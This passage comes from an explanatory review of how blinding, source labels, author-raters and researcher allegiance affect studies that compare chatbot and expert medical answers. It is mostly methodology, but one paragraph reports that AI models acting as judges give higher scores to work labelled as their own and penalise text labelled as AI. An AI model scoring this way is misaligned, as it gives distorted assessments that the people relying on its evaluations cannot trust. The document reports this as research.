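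The researchers revealed only then that GPT-5 had written some of the plans. They showed each rater 18 pairs of plans, each pair having one by GPT-5 and one by a specialist for the same patient, and asked which was the AI's. The raters were right in 17 of 54 attempts (31.5%), significantly worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The raters behind that average differed widely. One was right in 10 of 18 pairs, another in 6 and the third in only 1. Without the third rater, the average rises to 44.4%, which is compatible with guessing. The researchers also put GPT-5's plan at the top of the screen every time, so a rater who tended to pick the lower plan would have been wrong nearly every time without noticing anything about the text. Jonathan and colleagues report both problems and advise caution.

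The cover story was also less thoroughly tested than it may appear, because the researchers asked for guesses after revealing that some of the plans were the AI's, and they do not report asking whether anyone had suspected this earlier. Still, raters who could not pick out the AI's plan when they saw the two side by side and knew that one was the AI's are unlikely to have recognised it while scoring plans one at a time.

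Members of the same team had earlier tested GPT-4 on similar plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In that study the raters recognised between 67% and 94% of the AI's plans and scored the specialists' plans much higher on most measures. The two studies differed in the disorder, the raters and the rating form as well as the model, so the newer model may not be the reason for the change. Jonathan and colleagues point out that plans for body dysmorphic disorder draw on a narrower range of exercises, which may be easier for a model to imitate.

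*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) also reported a result below chance. The researchers built CaBot, an AI system that writes discussions of difficult cases, like the ones physicians write for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five physicians read pairs of discussions and identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 attempts (26%). One found "human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the physician's.

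### Measuring recognition with Bang's index

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares several ways trialists turn guesses into a single number. The simplest to apply here is Bang's blinding index, introduced in 2004. It is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong guesses, calculated separately for each treatment group. The index is about 0 for random guessing, 1 if every guess is right and −1 if every guess is wrong.

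When raters have to choose and cannot answer "don't know", the index depends only on *p*, the share of correct guesses. The share of wrong guesses is 1 − *p*, so the index is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. For the Hannover rater who made the one mistake, *p* is 0.986 and the index is about 0.97.

| Study | Correct guesses | Bang's index (2*p* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues, drug queries | 98.6% to 100% | 0.97 to 1 |
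| Plans for obsessive-compulsive disorder, GPT-4 | 67% to 94% | 0.34 to 0.88 |
| Nov and colleagues, chatbot's answers | 65.5% | 0.31 |
| Jonathan and colleagues, all raters | 31.5% | −0.37 |
| The same study, each rater | 55.6%, 33.3%, 5.6% | 0.11, −0.33, −0.89 |
| CaBot | 26% | −0.48 |

The formula does not work for the study by Moore and colleagues, because their rater chose among four answers and would have been right a quarter of the time by guessing.

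Researchers often take an index between −0.2 and 0.2 to mean good blinding, and some accept values up to 0.3. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues call these limits ad hoc and recommend looking at the estimate and its confidence interval instead. The interval is wide when there are few guesses. In the study of body dysmorphic disorder, the first rater guessed correctly 10 times out of 18, which gives an index of 0.11. That is within the usual limits, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

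A strongly negative index is not a sign of especially good blinding either. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a review of acupuncture trials, puts values of −0.2 or lower in a separate category, "opposite guess". The rater with an index of −0.89 may have told the two kinds of plan apart almost perfectly but swapped their labels. A mistaken belief held during scoring can bias the scores just as a correct one can, but in the opposite direction.

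A rater who often answers "can't tell" can also have a low index even when most of their guesses are right. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses for emergency patients, written by two AI models and two other physicians. One rater guessed the source correctly for 14.8% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.5%, which leaves 1.7% wrong. The index is 0.148 − 0.017, or about 0.13, and the researchers concluded that the blinding had worked. But when this rater guessed, the guess was right about nine times out of ten. The other rater was right for 2.7% and wrong for 12.7%, an index of −0.10. The blinding worked for most of the lists, but the first rater seems to have recognised some of them.

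Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an invented example with the same pattern, in which 15% of people guess correctly, nobody guesses wrongly and 85% don't know. Bang's index is 0.15, within the usual limits for good blinding. A newer index, which leaves out the "don't know" answers, is 1, the worst possible result. Researchers should therefore publish the numbers of right, wrong and "don't know" answers along with any index.

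### Why a guess is hard to interpret

A rater may guess the source correctly from an answer's quality rather than its style. Suppose a rater who thinks that chatbots give poor medical advice reads two answers, decides that the first is worse and concludes that the chatbot wrote it. If the chatbot's advice really is worse, the rater will usually be right, and the index will be high. But the rater formed the low opinion before guessing the source, so the guess cannot have caused it.

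The same habit leads raters to guess wrong when the AI does well. The physicians who took CaBot's discussions for human work also rated them higher than the real physicians' discussions on all four measures. Jonathan and colleagues suggest that their raters, too, expected poor work from an AI and used quality as a clue to the source. Their evidence is weaker, because the raters scored the two kinds of plan almost equally.

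This problem led the group behind CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials, to stop asking trialists to report how they had assessed the success of blinding. The group removed the request in the *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and doubts about its validity, and did not restore it in 2025. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explains that patients and clinicians often know how the patient has fared, so a correct guess may reflect a good inference about whether the treatment works. The group still encourages trialists who test blinding to report the test fully, along with its limitations.

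*Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* argues that dropping the requirement has made it harder to learn how expectations influence results. It accepts that nobody has settled whether effective treatments cause unblinding or unblinding makes treatments look effective.

CONSORT's objection is weaker for comparisons of written answers. Recovery can influence patients' guesses about their treatment, but researchers can show the same written answers to two panels, one that only guesses the source and one that only scores. The guessing panel might still use quality as a clue, so it would help to ask for reasons, as researchers did in a 2026 trial, *Dual-Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*. The reasons could help separate guesses based on quality, such as "it has the wrong dose", from those based on style, such as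 "chatbots always end like this".

Researchers can also use a guessing panel before the main study begins. The CONSORT group notes that testing for unblinding in advance may help to prevent it. If the panel can pick out the chatbot's answers in a trial batch, researchers still have time to change the format.

### Hiding the source, and what it costs

Giving every answer the same narrow format seems to be the most effective measure. The emergency diagnoses were short lists, and the plans for body dysmorphic disorder all had ten steps. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) compared tracings of the heart on ultrasound scans. An AI or a sonographer, a specialist in taking such scans, first estimated how well the heart was pumping, and a cardiologist then corrected the estimate. Of the 1,740 scans that the AI had assessed,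 the cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 557 and wrongly for 427, and were unsure about 756. The index is (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740, or about 0.07.

To blind the cardiologists, the researchers had to limit the AI. It could trace every heartbeat in a recording, and clinical guidelines recommend measuring several, but sonographers often trace only one, so the researchers showed the cardiologists only one heartbeat from the AI too. The trial was well blinded, but it tested a more limited AI than the one the researchers had.

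A narrow format makes empathy much harder to rate than correctness. Raters can judge whether a list of five diagnoses is correct, but the list shows almost no bedside manner. Removing fonts, headings and bullet points takes away less of what raters need to judge empathy. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* did this to answers from five AI models, and no rater reported recognising a model. However, all the answers came from AI, so the study did not test whether raters could tell AI answers from expert ones. The absence of such reports is also weaker evidence of blinding than results from asking raters to guess the source of each answer.

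Matching the answers' length removes one obvious clue and addresses the concern that raters may reward longer answers. But researchers then have to shorten the chatbot's answers or lengthen the physicians', and either changes what they are comparing. A busy physician's short reply may reflect how that physician normally works. As a compromise, *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, a 2026 study, suggested that clinicians write 150 to 250 words but did not require it, and set no word limit for the AI. This lets the clinicians write naturally but does not guarantee that the lengths match.

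Rewriting both answers in one style would be a stronger disguise. Russell and colleagues tested similar disguises on articles, first paraphrasing the AI text and later instructing a model to write more like a human. The majority vote of the five experienced readers was still right on all 60 articles in each batch. But one of the five missed all 30 AI articles written to sound human, so a disguise may fool a single rater even when the panel's majority vote is right.

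Thoroughly rewriting the answers might hide their source from everyone, but it would also change their tone, which is much of what raters judge when they score empathy. If a physician writes "Sounds like you will be fine" and an editor turns it into two warm sentences, the raters are scoring the editor's wording instead of the physician's. Rewriting is better suited to comparisons of medical content.

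A cover story leaves the answers unchanged. Ramos describes a study in which participants chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The study had only 21 participants, but it suggests that people miss many clues when they have no reason to look for them. Researchers can also avoid telling a false story by not mentioning the AI at all. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* (2026) asked raters to compare answers A and B without telling them that one came from an AI.

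A cover story requires researchers to mislead the raters, who are often their colleagues. It also cannot work if the raters helped to design the study, because they would know what they were comparing. It may become less convincing as raters learn to expect AI text everywhere, and a rater who has used chatbots for years may suspect one without any prompting.

Finally, researchers have to decide when to ask raters to guess the source. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists first judged whether an AI had produced the material and then made their own diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore could not influence the guess, and the index was close to 0 for both sources. But asking first draws attention to the source and would expose any cover story. The CaBot researchers also asked first, so their physicians had already attributed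 most of CaBot's discussions to a human when they scored them, and may have scored them more generously as a result.

Asking raters to guess the source only after they have scored an answer protects the scores, but the score may then influence the guess. In a study without a cover story, asking after each answer lets researchers compare the results for right, wrong and uncertain guesses. He and colleagues did this in the heart trial. When the cardiologists thought the first estimate was the AI's, they changed the AI's estimates by an average of 3.64 percentage points and the sonographers' by 3.82. When they thought it was a sonographer's, the changes were 3.38 and 4.00. The cardiologists changed the AI's estimates less in both cases, so their belief about the source is unlikely to explain the whole result.

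The AI's lead was largest when the cardiologists were unsure of the source, at 1.85 points against 3.56. They may have judged most fairly when they had no belief about the source. But they guessed after making their corrections, and an estimate that needed little correction may have given them less evidence for a guess. The same comparison is impossible for Hannover because there was only one wrong guess.

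## Which way does knowing the source push a rating, and how far?

In drug trials, assessors who know which treatment a patient received usually err in favour of the new one, presumably because they hope it works. Raters who compare an AI's answers with an expert's could lean either way, because some are enthusiastic about the technology and others distrust it or think only a person can be kind. Physicians who judge colleagues against a chatbot may also want their profession to win. Such loyalty may be one reason the Hannover raters nearly always chose the physicians' answers, although the chatbot's mistakes could also explain it.

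Researchers separate the effect of the source from the effect of the words by showing people the same text and changing only the label. The resulting change in the rating is called the label effect. In most of these experiments, an AI label lowers the rating, usually by a modest amount. However, most participants were members of the public, and experts may react differently.

### The same text with a different label

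In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 1,050 people four short exchanges in which someone asks for medical advice on subjects such as giving up smoking and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. The researchers told a third of the participants that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that a physician had worked with an AI.

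Participants rated the answers as less empathetic and less reliable if they thought an AI had written them. Answers labelled as coming from an AI and a physician together scored no better than those labelled as coming from an AI alone. The label made no difference to how easy people found the answers to understand. The pattern was the same in a second study, with 1,230 people in the UK, where the AI label also made people less willing to follow the advice.

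In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described an emotional experience of their own and read an AI-written reply that they believed came from either a person or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them, mainly when the replies expressed shared feeling or care. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of these studies as a class project with a newer model and found a somewhat larger effect.

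Rubin and colleagues also found that people rated a supposedly human reply as less empathetic if they suspected that an AI had helped to write it. This is closer to a formally blinded comparison, where raters have only their suspicions. But a cold reply could have prompted the suspicion. Zhao found no significant link of this kind in a much smaller sample.

In Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 1,502 American adults judged health advice from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They rated the human nurse's advice the most credible, and their ratings of the two AIs did not differ significantly. An AI label lowered ratings by 0.32 to 0.40 points on the five-point scale, about as much as the 0.34-point drop for advice that went against common expectations.

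| Study | Raters | What they rated | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 adults | Empathy of medical advice | 0.27 standard deviations lower |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | The same adults | Reliability of medical advice | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Rubin and colleagues, study 1a | 725 adults | Empathy of a personal reply | 0.34 standard deviations lower |
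| Zhao | 272 adults | Empathy of a personal reply | 0.47 standard deviations lower |
| Landrum and colleagues | 1,502 adults | Credibility of health advice | 0.32 to 0.40 points lower, out of 5 |

The label does not always matter. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. Labelling the arguments as written by an AI or a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most participants believed the labels. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. They argue that resistance to AI depends strongly on the context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

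### Better words, worse label

If an AI label lowers ratings, raters who recognise a chatbot's answers should score them too low, and the 2023 study would understate the chatbot's lead. Whether the label could cancel that lead depends on how much it changes ratings compared with the text itself.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment, reported in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Each member read replies to hypothetical patients' messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. Either ChatGPT or physicians had written each reply, and the researchers labelled it as the AI's, as the clinician's or not at all, regardless of who wrote it.

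On a five-point satisfaction scale, ChatGPT's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the physicians' replies. Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered its score by 0.13 points compared with labelling it as the clinician's. Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on the true author, so the second figure can be subtracted from the first. If both were labelled truthfully, an AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a physician's. Unlabelled replies scored about the same as those labelled as the clinician's, perhaps because patients assumed that a person had written them.

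Other researchers have also found that the AI's wording affects ratings more than its label does. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people compare replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of people, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

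Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether a person or an AI would reply. Participants usually chose a person, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they chose the AI. People who choose an AI may be more inclined to like what it writes, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns the source at random.

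Telling raters the source can also remove a small lead. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles, with GPT-4's versions in the same styles, and chose the passage that better matched each style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

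The gap between the chatbot's and the experts' ratings was much larger in the 2023 study. If that study's raters recognised the chatbot's answers and reacted as these members of the public did, better blinding would have increased the chatbot's lead. But the raters were health professionals judging work like their own, and there is little evidence on how such raters react.

### Why the direction depends on the rater

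Even among the public, reactions to an AI label vary. Landrum and colleagues measured scepticism of medicine by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "home remedies are often better than those prescribed by a doctor". More sceptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent than less sceptical participants did. But the researchers estimated that only people about two and a half standard deviations more sceptical than average would rate it above the human nurse.

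The raters closest to a panel of professionals in these label experiments were 84 graduate students in clinical psychology. According to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, a news report on the experiment, the AI's text was rated higher for empathy only until people learned that a machine had written it. In *Human or machine?*, a 2026 study of people correcting translations, participants gave translations an average of 12.35 out of 15 when they were labeled as AI and 13.67 when they were labeled as human. Participants also made more corrections when they thought an AI had translated the text.

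Physicians can also trust AI too much. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians, whatever their attitude to AI, gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Following a recommendation is a different task from scoring an answer, but the result shows that professional training does not guarantee scepticism about AI.

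Labels also affect AI models used as raters. Haverals and Martin gave their test to 13 models, which chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The models were more biased than people against writing labelled as AI, with a gap between correct and swapped labels of 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people.

A language model can score work higher when a label says the work is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story ideas on seven-point scales. The models gave the same set 0.29 to 0.57 points more when the label read "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to another language model, regardless of which model had really made it. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own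 sets once the researchers had allowed for the quality of the sets and excluded two models that gave nearly everything the same scores.

### Five physicians with and without blinding

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings by the same five physicians. They worked at a hospital in southern Israel, and none had formal training in language models. In the first stage, each physician put five difficult cases from their own practice to three AI systems: GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, which is designed for medicine. They could ask up to ten questions per case, and they knew which system had produced each answer when they rated it.

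In the second stage, each physician sent five new cases to the research team. For every case, the team returned three AI answers and one that a researcher had written without AI, all in a similar layout, length and style. The physicians rated them without knowing which was which.

The median score for AI answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both the 75 unblinded and the 75 blinded ratings. The two sets of ratings did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.90).

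The two stages differed in more than blinding, so comparing them does not show that blinding makes no difference. The physicians rated answers to different questions in each stage, according to the methods and the list of limitations, although one figure caption describes the questions as the same. The physicians questioned the AI systems themselves in the first stage, while trained researchers did so in the second. The answers also differed in substance. The team judged 99% of the cited sources relevant in the first stage and 86% in the second.

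Some of these differences could have hidden a bias. Ben Shitrit and colleagues expected physicians to be more satisfied with answers they had obtained themselves. If this satisfaction raised the unblinded scores while distrust of AI lowered them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The blinding also hid little from the physicians, because they knew that one answer in four came from a person. In the second stage, they could assume any given answer was probably the AI's. A rater who is 75% sure of the source may not score very differently from one who is certain.

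Finally, the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.26 points if the scores varied little, or 0.52 if they varied more. The label penalty that Cavalier and colleagues found was 0.13 points, half the smaller figure. The 150 ratings also came from only five physicians, whose habits could easily have affected the result. The study is evidence against a very large bias in these physicians, but it could have missed a bias of the size found in the label experiments.

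### How large would the bias have to be?

None of these studies measured the bias of the raters in the 2023 study, but a simple calculation can show how much bias it would take to produce their preference for the chatbot. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published study.

Suppose that bias alone decides a share *b* of the comparisons, always in the AI's favour. The raters judge the rest on merit, and choose the AI in a share *p* of those. The observed preference for the AI is then:

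*b* + (1 − *b*)*p*

If the two kinds of answer are equally good, *p* is 0.5, and *b* would have to be about 57% to produce the 78.6% that Ayers and colleagues observed. Raters would have picked the chatbot because of bias in about 335 of the 585 evaluations. The other 250 would have split evenly, giving the chatbot 335 + 125 = 460 wins, or 78.6%.

Against the longest quarter of the physicians' answers, where the preference was 62.0%, a bias of 24% would be enough. The share needed also depends on how good the chatbot's answers really were:

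| Preference for the AI on merit (*p*) | Bias needed to reach 78.6% | Bias needed to reach 62.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 37% |
| 50% | 57% | 24% |
| 60% | 47% | 5% |
| 70% | 29% | None |

The experiment by Haverals and Martin can test the model, although the bias there favoured the human. If labels decide a share *b* of the choices and the AI's version wins a share *p* of the rest, it should win (1 − *b*)*p* of the time with correct labels and *b* + (1 − *b*)*p* with swapped ones. Readers chose it 47.8% and 61.5% of the time, so *b* is the difference, 13.7%. This implies that *p* is 55.4%, almost exactly the 55.3% observed when readers chose without labels. The model fits the AI raters less closely, predicting 45.4% when the actual figure was 49.4%.

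Turning a tie into 78.6% would take a bias about four times as large as the one these readers showed, and in the opposite direction. The 24% needed for the longest answers is less than twice as large as the readers' bias. Length and bias could also both have contributed. If the chatbot's longer answers account for the fall from 78.6% to 62.0%, bias would only have to explain the remaining 12 points above a tie.

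The model leaves out bias against AI. If the raters recognised every chatbot answer and leaned against AI as much as the readers of Queneau did, their 78.6% preference for the chatbot would have been about 91% on merit alone. If some raters favoured AI and others opposed it, their biases would partly cancel. The model also counts anything other than the source as merit, including a liking for long answers.

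Bias may raise every score for the favoured kind of answer a little, changing the result only in close comparisons. It is unlikely to decide some comparisons outright and leave the others unaffected. If the scores for both kinds of answer follow a bell curve with the same spread, and vary independently, we can calculate how far a given increase would shift preferences. A label effect the size of the one for empathy in the first study by Reis and colleagues, 0.27 standard deviations, would turn an even split into a preference for the AI in about 58% of comparisons, if it favoured the AI. Reaching 62.0% would require 0.43 standard deviations, and reaching 78.6% would require 1.12.

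The larger figure is about as large as the most extreme bias Hróbjartsson and colleagues found in clinical trials, and the smaller one is well within their range.

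## What changes when the raters are the authors?

The five author-raters in the 2023 study did not all have the same role. The article credits Faix and Smith with the study's concept and design. Faix also worked on the statistics, and Smith obtained funding and helped draft the paper. Kelley also helped draft it. The article lists Goodman and Hogarth only for work on the data and revising the text.

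An author-rater may have helped to form the hypothesis, or may have done little beyond scoring answers and commenting on a draft. How much this matters depends on how authorship could change a score and whether blinding would prevent it.

### Four ways authorship can bias a score

| What the author brings | How it could change a score | Does effective blinding remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the hypothesis | The rater reads the chatbot's answers more charitably because the team expects them to be good | Yes |
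| Desire for a publishable result | The rater favours the side whose win would make a better paper | Mostly |
| Financial or career interest | The rater favours the side that helps their company, employer or profession | Yes |
| The team's idea of a good answer | The rater rewards qualities that the team already values | No |

Raters who cannot tell which answer came from the chatbot cannot favour it. But a rater who wants a striking result could still exaggerate any difference they notice, giving two answers a 5 and a 2 where someone else would give a 4 and a 3. This would widen the gap between the chatbot's scores and the experts'.

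An author's interests can favor either the AI or the experts. Hogarth disclosed in the 2023 article that he advised LifeLink, a company that makes health care chatbots. The authors' affiliations in the Hannover study include the medical school whose drug information service was compared with ChatGPT. Neither fact shows that anyone scored unfairly.

A shared idea of a good answer is harder to deal with, because it affects the ratings even if the blinding is perfect. Krichevsky and colleagues defined the quality of information partly as "parsimony", meaning that an answer should not dwell on irrelevant or redundant points. A long answer full of general advice loses marks under that definition, but it might gain them from a team that valued thoroughness and reassurance. Krichevsky helped design the study's methods and then served as one of its three raters, so he was applying a standard he had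 probably helped write.

Nobody can rate quality without a standard, but readers may take the scores for the judgement of a profession when they reflect the preferences of one team. Ayers and colleagues report no definition of quality or empathy, which left more room for their raters' own ideas of both.

### Experimenters who find what they expect

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal began to study how researchers' expectations influence their results. In one experiment, he and Kermit Fode had students show photographs of faces to volunteers, who rated how successful the people looked. Rosenthal and Fode told some students to expect high ratings and others low ones. The students tended to get the ratings they expected.

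The psychologist Theodore Barber and his colleagues tried five times to repeat such results and mostly failed. *From Experimenter Bias Effects To the Open Science Movement* (Holtz, 2021) recounts the dispute that followed. Rosenthal replied that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, and he combined the studies using techniques later known as meta-analysis. The combined results still suggested an effect, though Holtz thinks it was probably smaller than in the first experiments.

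Rosenthal and Rubin (1978), in *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, pooled 345 experiments on subjects including reaction times, inkblot tests and animal learning. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects and Human Performance Research*, report that the average effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.33. If half of the experimenters expect high scores and half expect low ones, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between the two groups' average results. The average effect may be too high, because researchers often leave negative results unpublished, which Rosenthal named the "file drawer" problem in 1979.

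Even if the figure is right, it does not measure the bias of an author who rates written answers. Rosenthal and Rubin describe an effect in which experimenters unwittingly treat their subjects differently and so help produce the response they expect. A written answer stays the same whoever reads it, so raters' expectations can only change how they read it. This is the observer bias that Hróbjartsson's team measured in clinical trials.

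Rosenthal's work is more relevant to studies with outside raters. When an author explains the task to them, the author is the experimenter and the raters are the subjects, who may pick up what the author hopes to find. Researchers can reduce this risk by using written instructions or having someone who does not know the hypothesis brief the raters.

Harris and Rosenthal also recommend experiments that vary raters' expectations. In a chatbot study, researchers could tell half of the raters that earlier studies favoured the AI and the other half that earlier studies favoured physicians, then have everyone score the same unlabelled answers. The difference between the two groups' scores would show how much expectation alone changes a score.

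### Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials

Psychotherapy researchers often favour one therapy, and some invented the one they are testing. Their belief that it is superior is called researcher allegiance. This is a closer parallel to author-raters than Rosenthal's experiments are, because it concerns the people who design a study and write it up.

Psychotherapy trials tend to favour the therapy that the researchers prefer, a pattern known as the allegiance effect. An influential 1999 paper by Lester Luborsky and colleagues found that allegiance explained 69% of the variance in outcomes between therapies, according to Winter (2010) in *allegiance revisited*. Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variance.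 The correlation also depended on whether the reviewers were committed to the idea that allegiance causes bias, so research on allegiance may itself be biased by allegiance.

In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 240 trials, most of which compared a therapy with usual care, a waiting list or a similar control. They counted a trial as allegiant if, for example, one of its authors had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was on average 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials as in the others (95% confidence interval, 1.03 to 1.66).

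The average hides large differences:

- For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most heavily studied type, the ratio was 1.07 and the interval included 1.
- When an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, it was 2.39, with a wide interval of 1.15 to 4.99.
- When authors had weaker ties to the therapy, such as training or supervision alone, it was 0.64, and the interval again included 1.

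None of these figures proves that allegiance causes bias, because researchers may prefer a therapy because it works better, and even fair trials would then favour it. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* therefore distinguishes between allegiance as a possible confounder and allegiance as a proven cause.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They used only trials comparing versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, which they assumed were equally effective. If allegiance only reflects real differences, it should not predict the results of these trials. It explained 12% of the variance across 29 comparisons. This is evidence of bias, provided the therapies really are equally effective.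 The results varied little, however, so 12% of the variance is a small amount.

Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, matched 19 pairs of studies that compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but were run by researchers with opposite preferences. In 10 pairs the results fitted allegiance bias, because either each team found its preferred therapy superior or one team did and the other found no difference. *Allegiance Association or Bias?*, a thesis on the same question, reports this pattern in five of the seven most closely matched pairs, while real differences between the therapies seemed the better explanation for a minority of pairs.

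Rosenthal's reply to Barber is also a problem for this test, because if one team finds a significant advantage and the other finds none, the results may differ only by chance. Pairs in which each team finds its own therapy superior are much stronger evidence.

Other studies found that allegiance had little or no effect. *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects* (Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial of three treatments for binge eating run jointly by investigators with different allegiances. The treatments' relative results did not differ between sites. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds. Allegiance made a significant difference to only two of five outcomes, and not to symptoms at the end of treatment.

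Allegiance probably biases some trials, but not all, and careful methods seem to limit the bias. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, an analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies, found that allegiance and results were more strongly linked in weaker studies. Dragioti and colleagues found a ratio of 1.54 when nobody had checked whether therapists delivered the therapy as intended, and 0.99 when someone had. The intervals overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

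If that contrast is real, much of the bias arises while therapists deliver the treatment, before anyone judges the outcome. In a comparison of AI and expert answers, the equivalent stage is choosing the questions, writing the prompts and finding the human answers. Authors who believe in chatbots might unwittingly choose weak human answers, and authors who distrust them might use a poor prompt. The comparison would then be unfair even if outside raters scored the answers accurately.

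### Separating the judge from the investigator

In clinical trials, the people who judge the results are often not the ones who treat the patients. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* (Wartolowska, Beard and Carr, 2018) describes surgical trials in which a blinded pathologist or staff at another hospital assessed the results. In many of the trials it reviews, the surgeon knew which operation the patient had received but took no part in the later care or assessment.

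Large trials of heart disease and stroke often use an endpoint adjudication committee. When a patient may have had a heart attack, the local hospital sends the committee the records, with any mention of the treatment removed. Usually two specialists on the committee separately judge whether the event meets the trial's written definition, and a third person or the whole committee settles any disagreement.

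Cancer trials have a similar system called blinded independent central review. A patient's own doctors use scans to judge whether a tumour has grown, which affects whether they continue the treatment. Radiologists outside the hospital later read the same scans without knowing the treatment or, usually, what the local doctors concluded.

Local and central judges often disagree about individual patients, particularly about when a tumour began to grow, but their estimates of the treatment's effect are usually similar. If the local doctors make as many mistakes in one group as in the other, the mistakes largely cancel out. Some trialists therefore question whether central review of every case is worth the cost. One exception is the wrinkle filler trial, where the unblinded doctors saw far more benefit.

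This similarity gives only limited reassurance about author-raters. In many drug trials the local doctors are blinded too, so a committee has little bias to correct. The doctors also work from written definitions of a heart attack or tumour growth, and most of the many doctors in a large trial have little stake in its result. A panel of three or five authors who rate empathy without a definition and may recognise the chatbot's style has none of these protections.

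Central review also has weaknesses that an outside panel would avoid. A committee may never hear about an event that the local doctors missed. In cancer trials, doctors may stop scanning a patient once they decide the tumour has grown, which leaves the central radiologists with missing data if they disagree. Written answers do not change or disappear, so an outside panel can judge the same material as the authors did.

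### Two author panels with opposite results

Author-raters do not always favour AI. The three on the Hannover panel preferred the chatbot's answer in only 3 of 210 comparisons (1.4%), compared with 78.6% in the 2023 study. The two teams used very similar rating methods.

The studies differed in other ways that could explain the results:

| | 2023 study | Hannover study |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Members of the public | Mostly physicians, about their patients |
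| Language | English | German |
| Who answered | A volunteer on Reddit | A drug information service |
| Checks on the human answer | None reported | Discussion with a senior physician, who had to approve it |

Krichevsky and colleagues report that the Hannover service typically took between 30 minutes and two hours to prepare an answer. They suggest that ChatGPT can handle questions from the public but has difficulty matching professionals advising other professionals. They add that the model was trained mostly on English text, which may have disadvantaged it in German.

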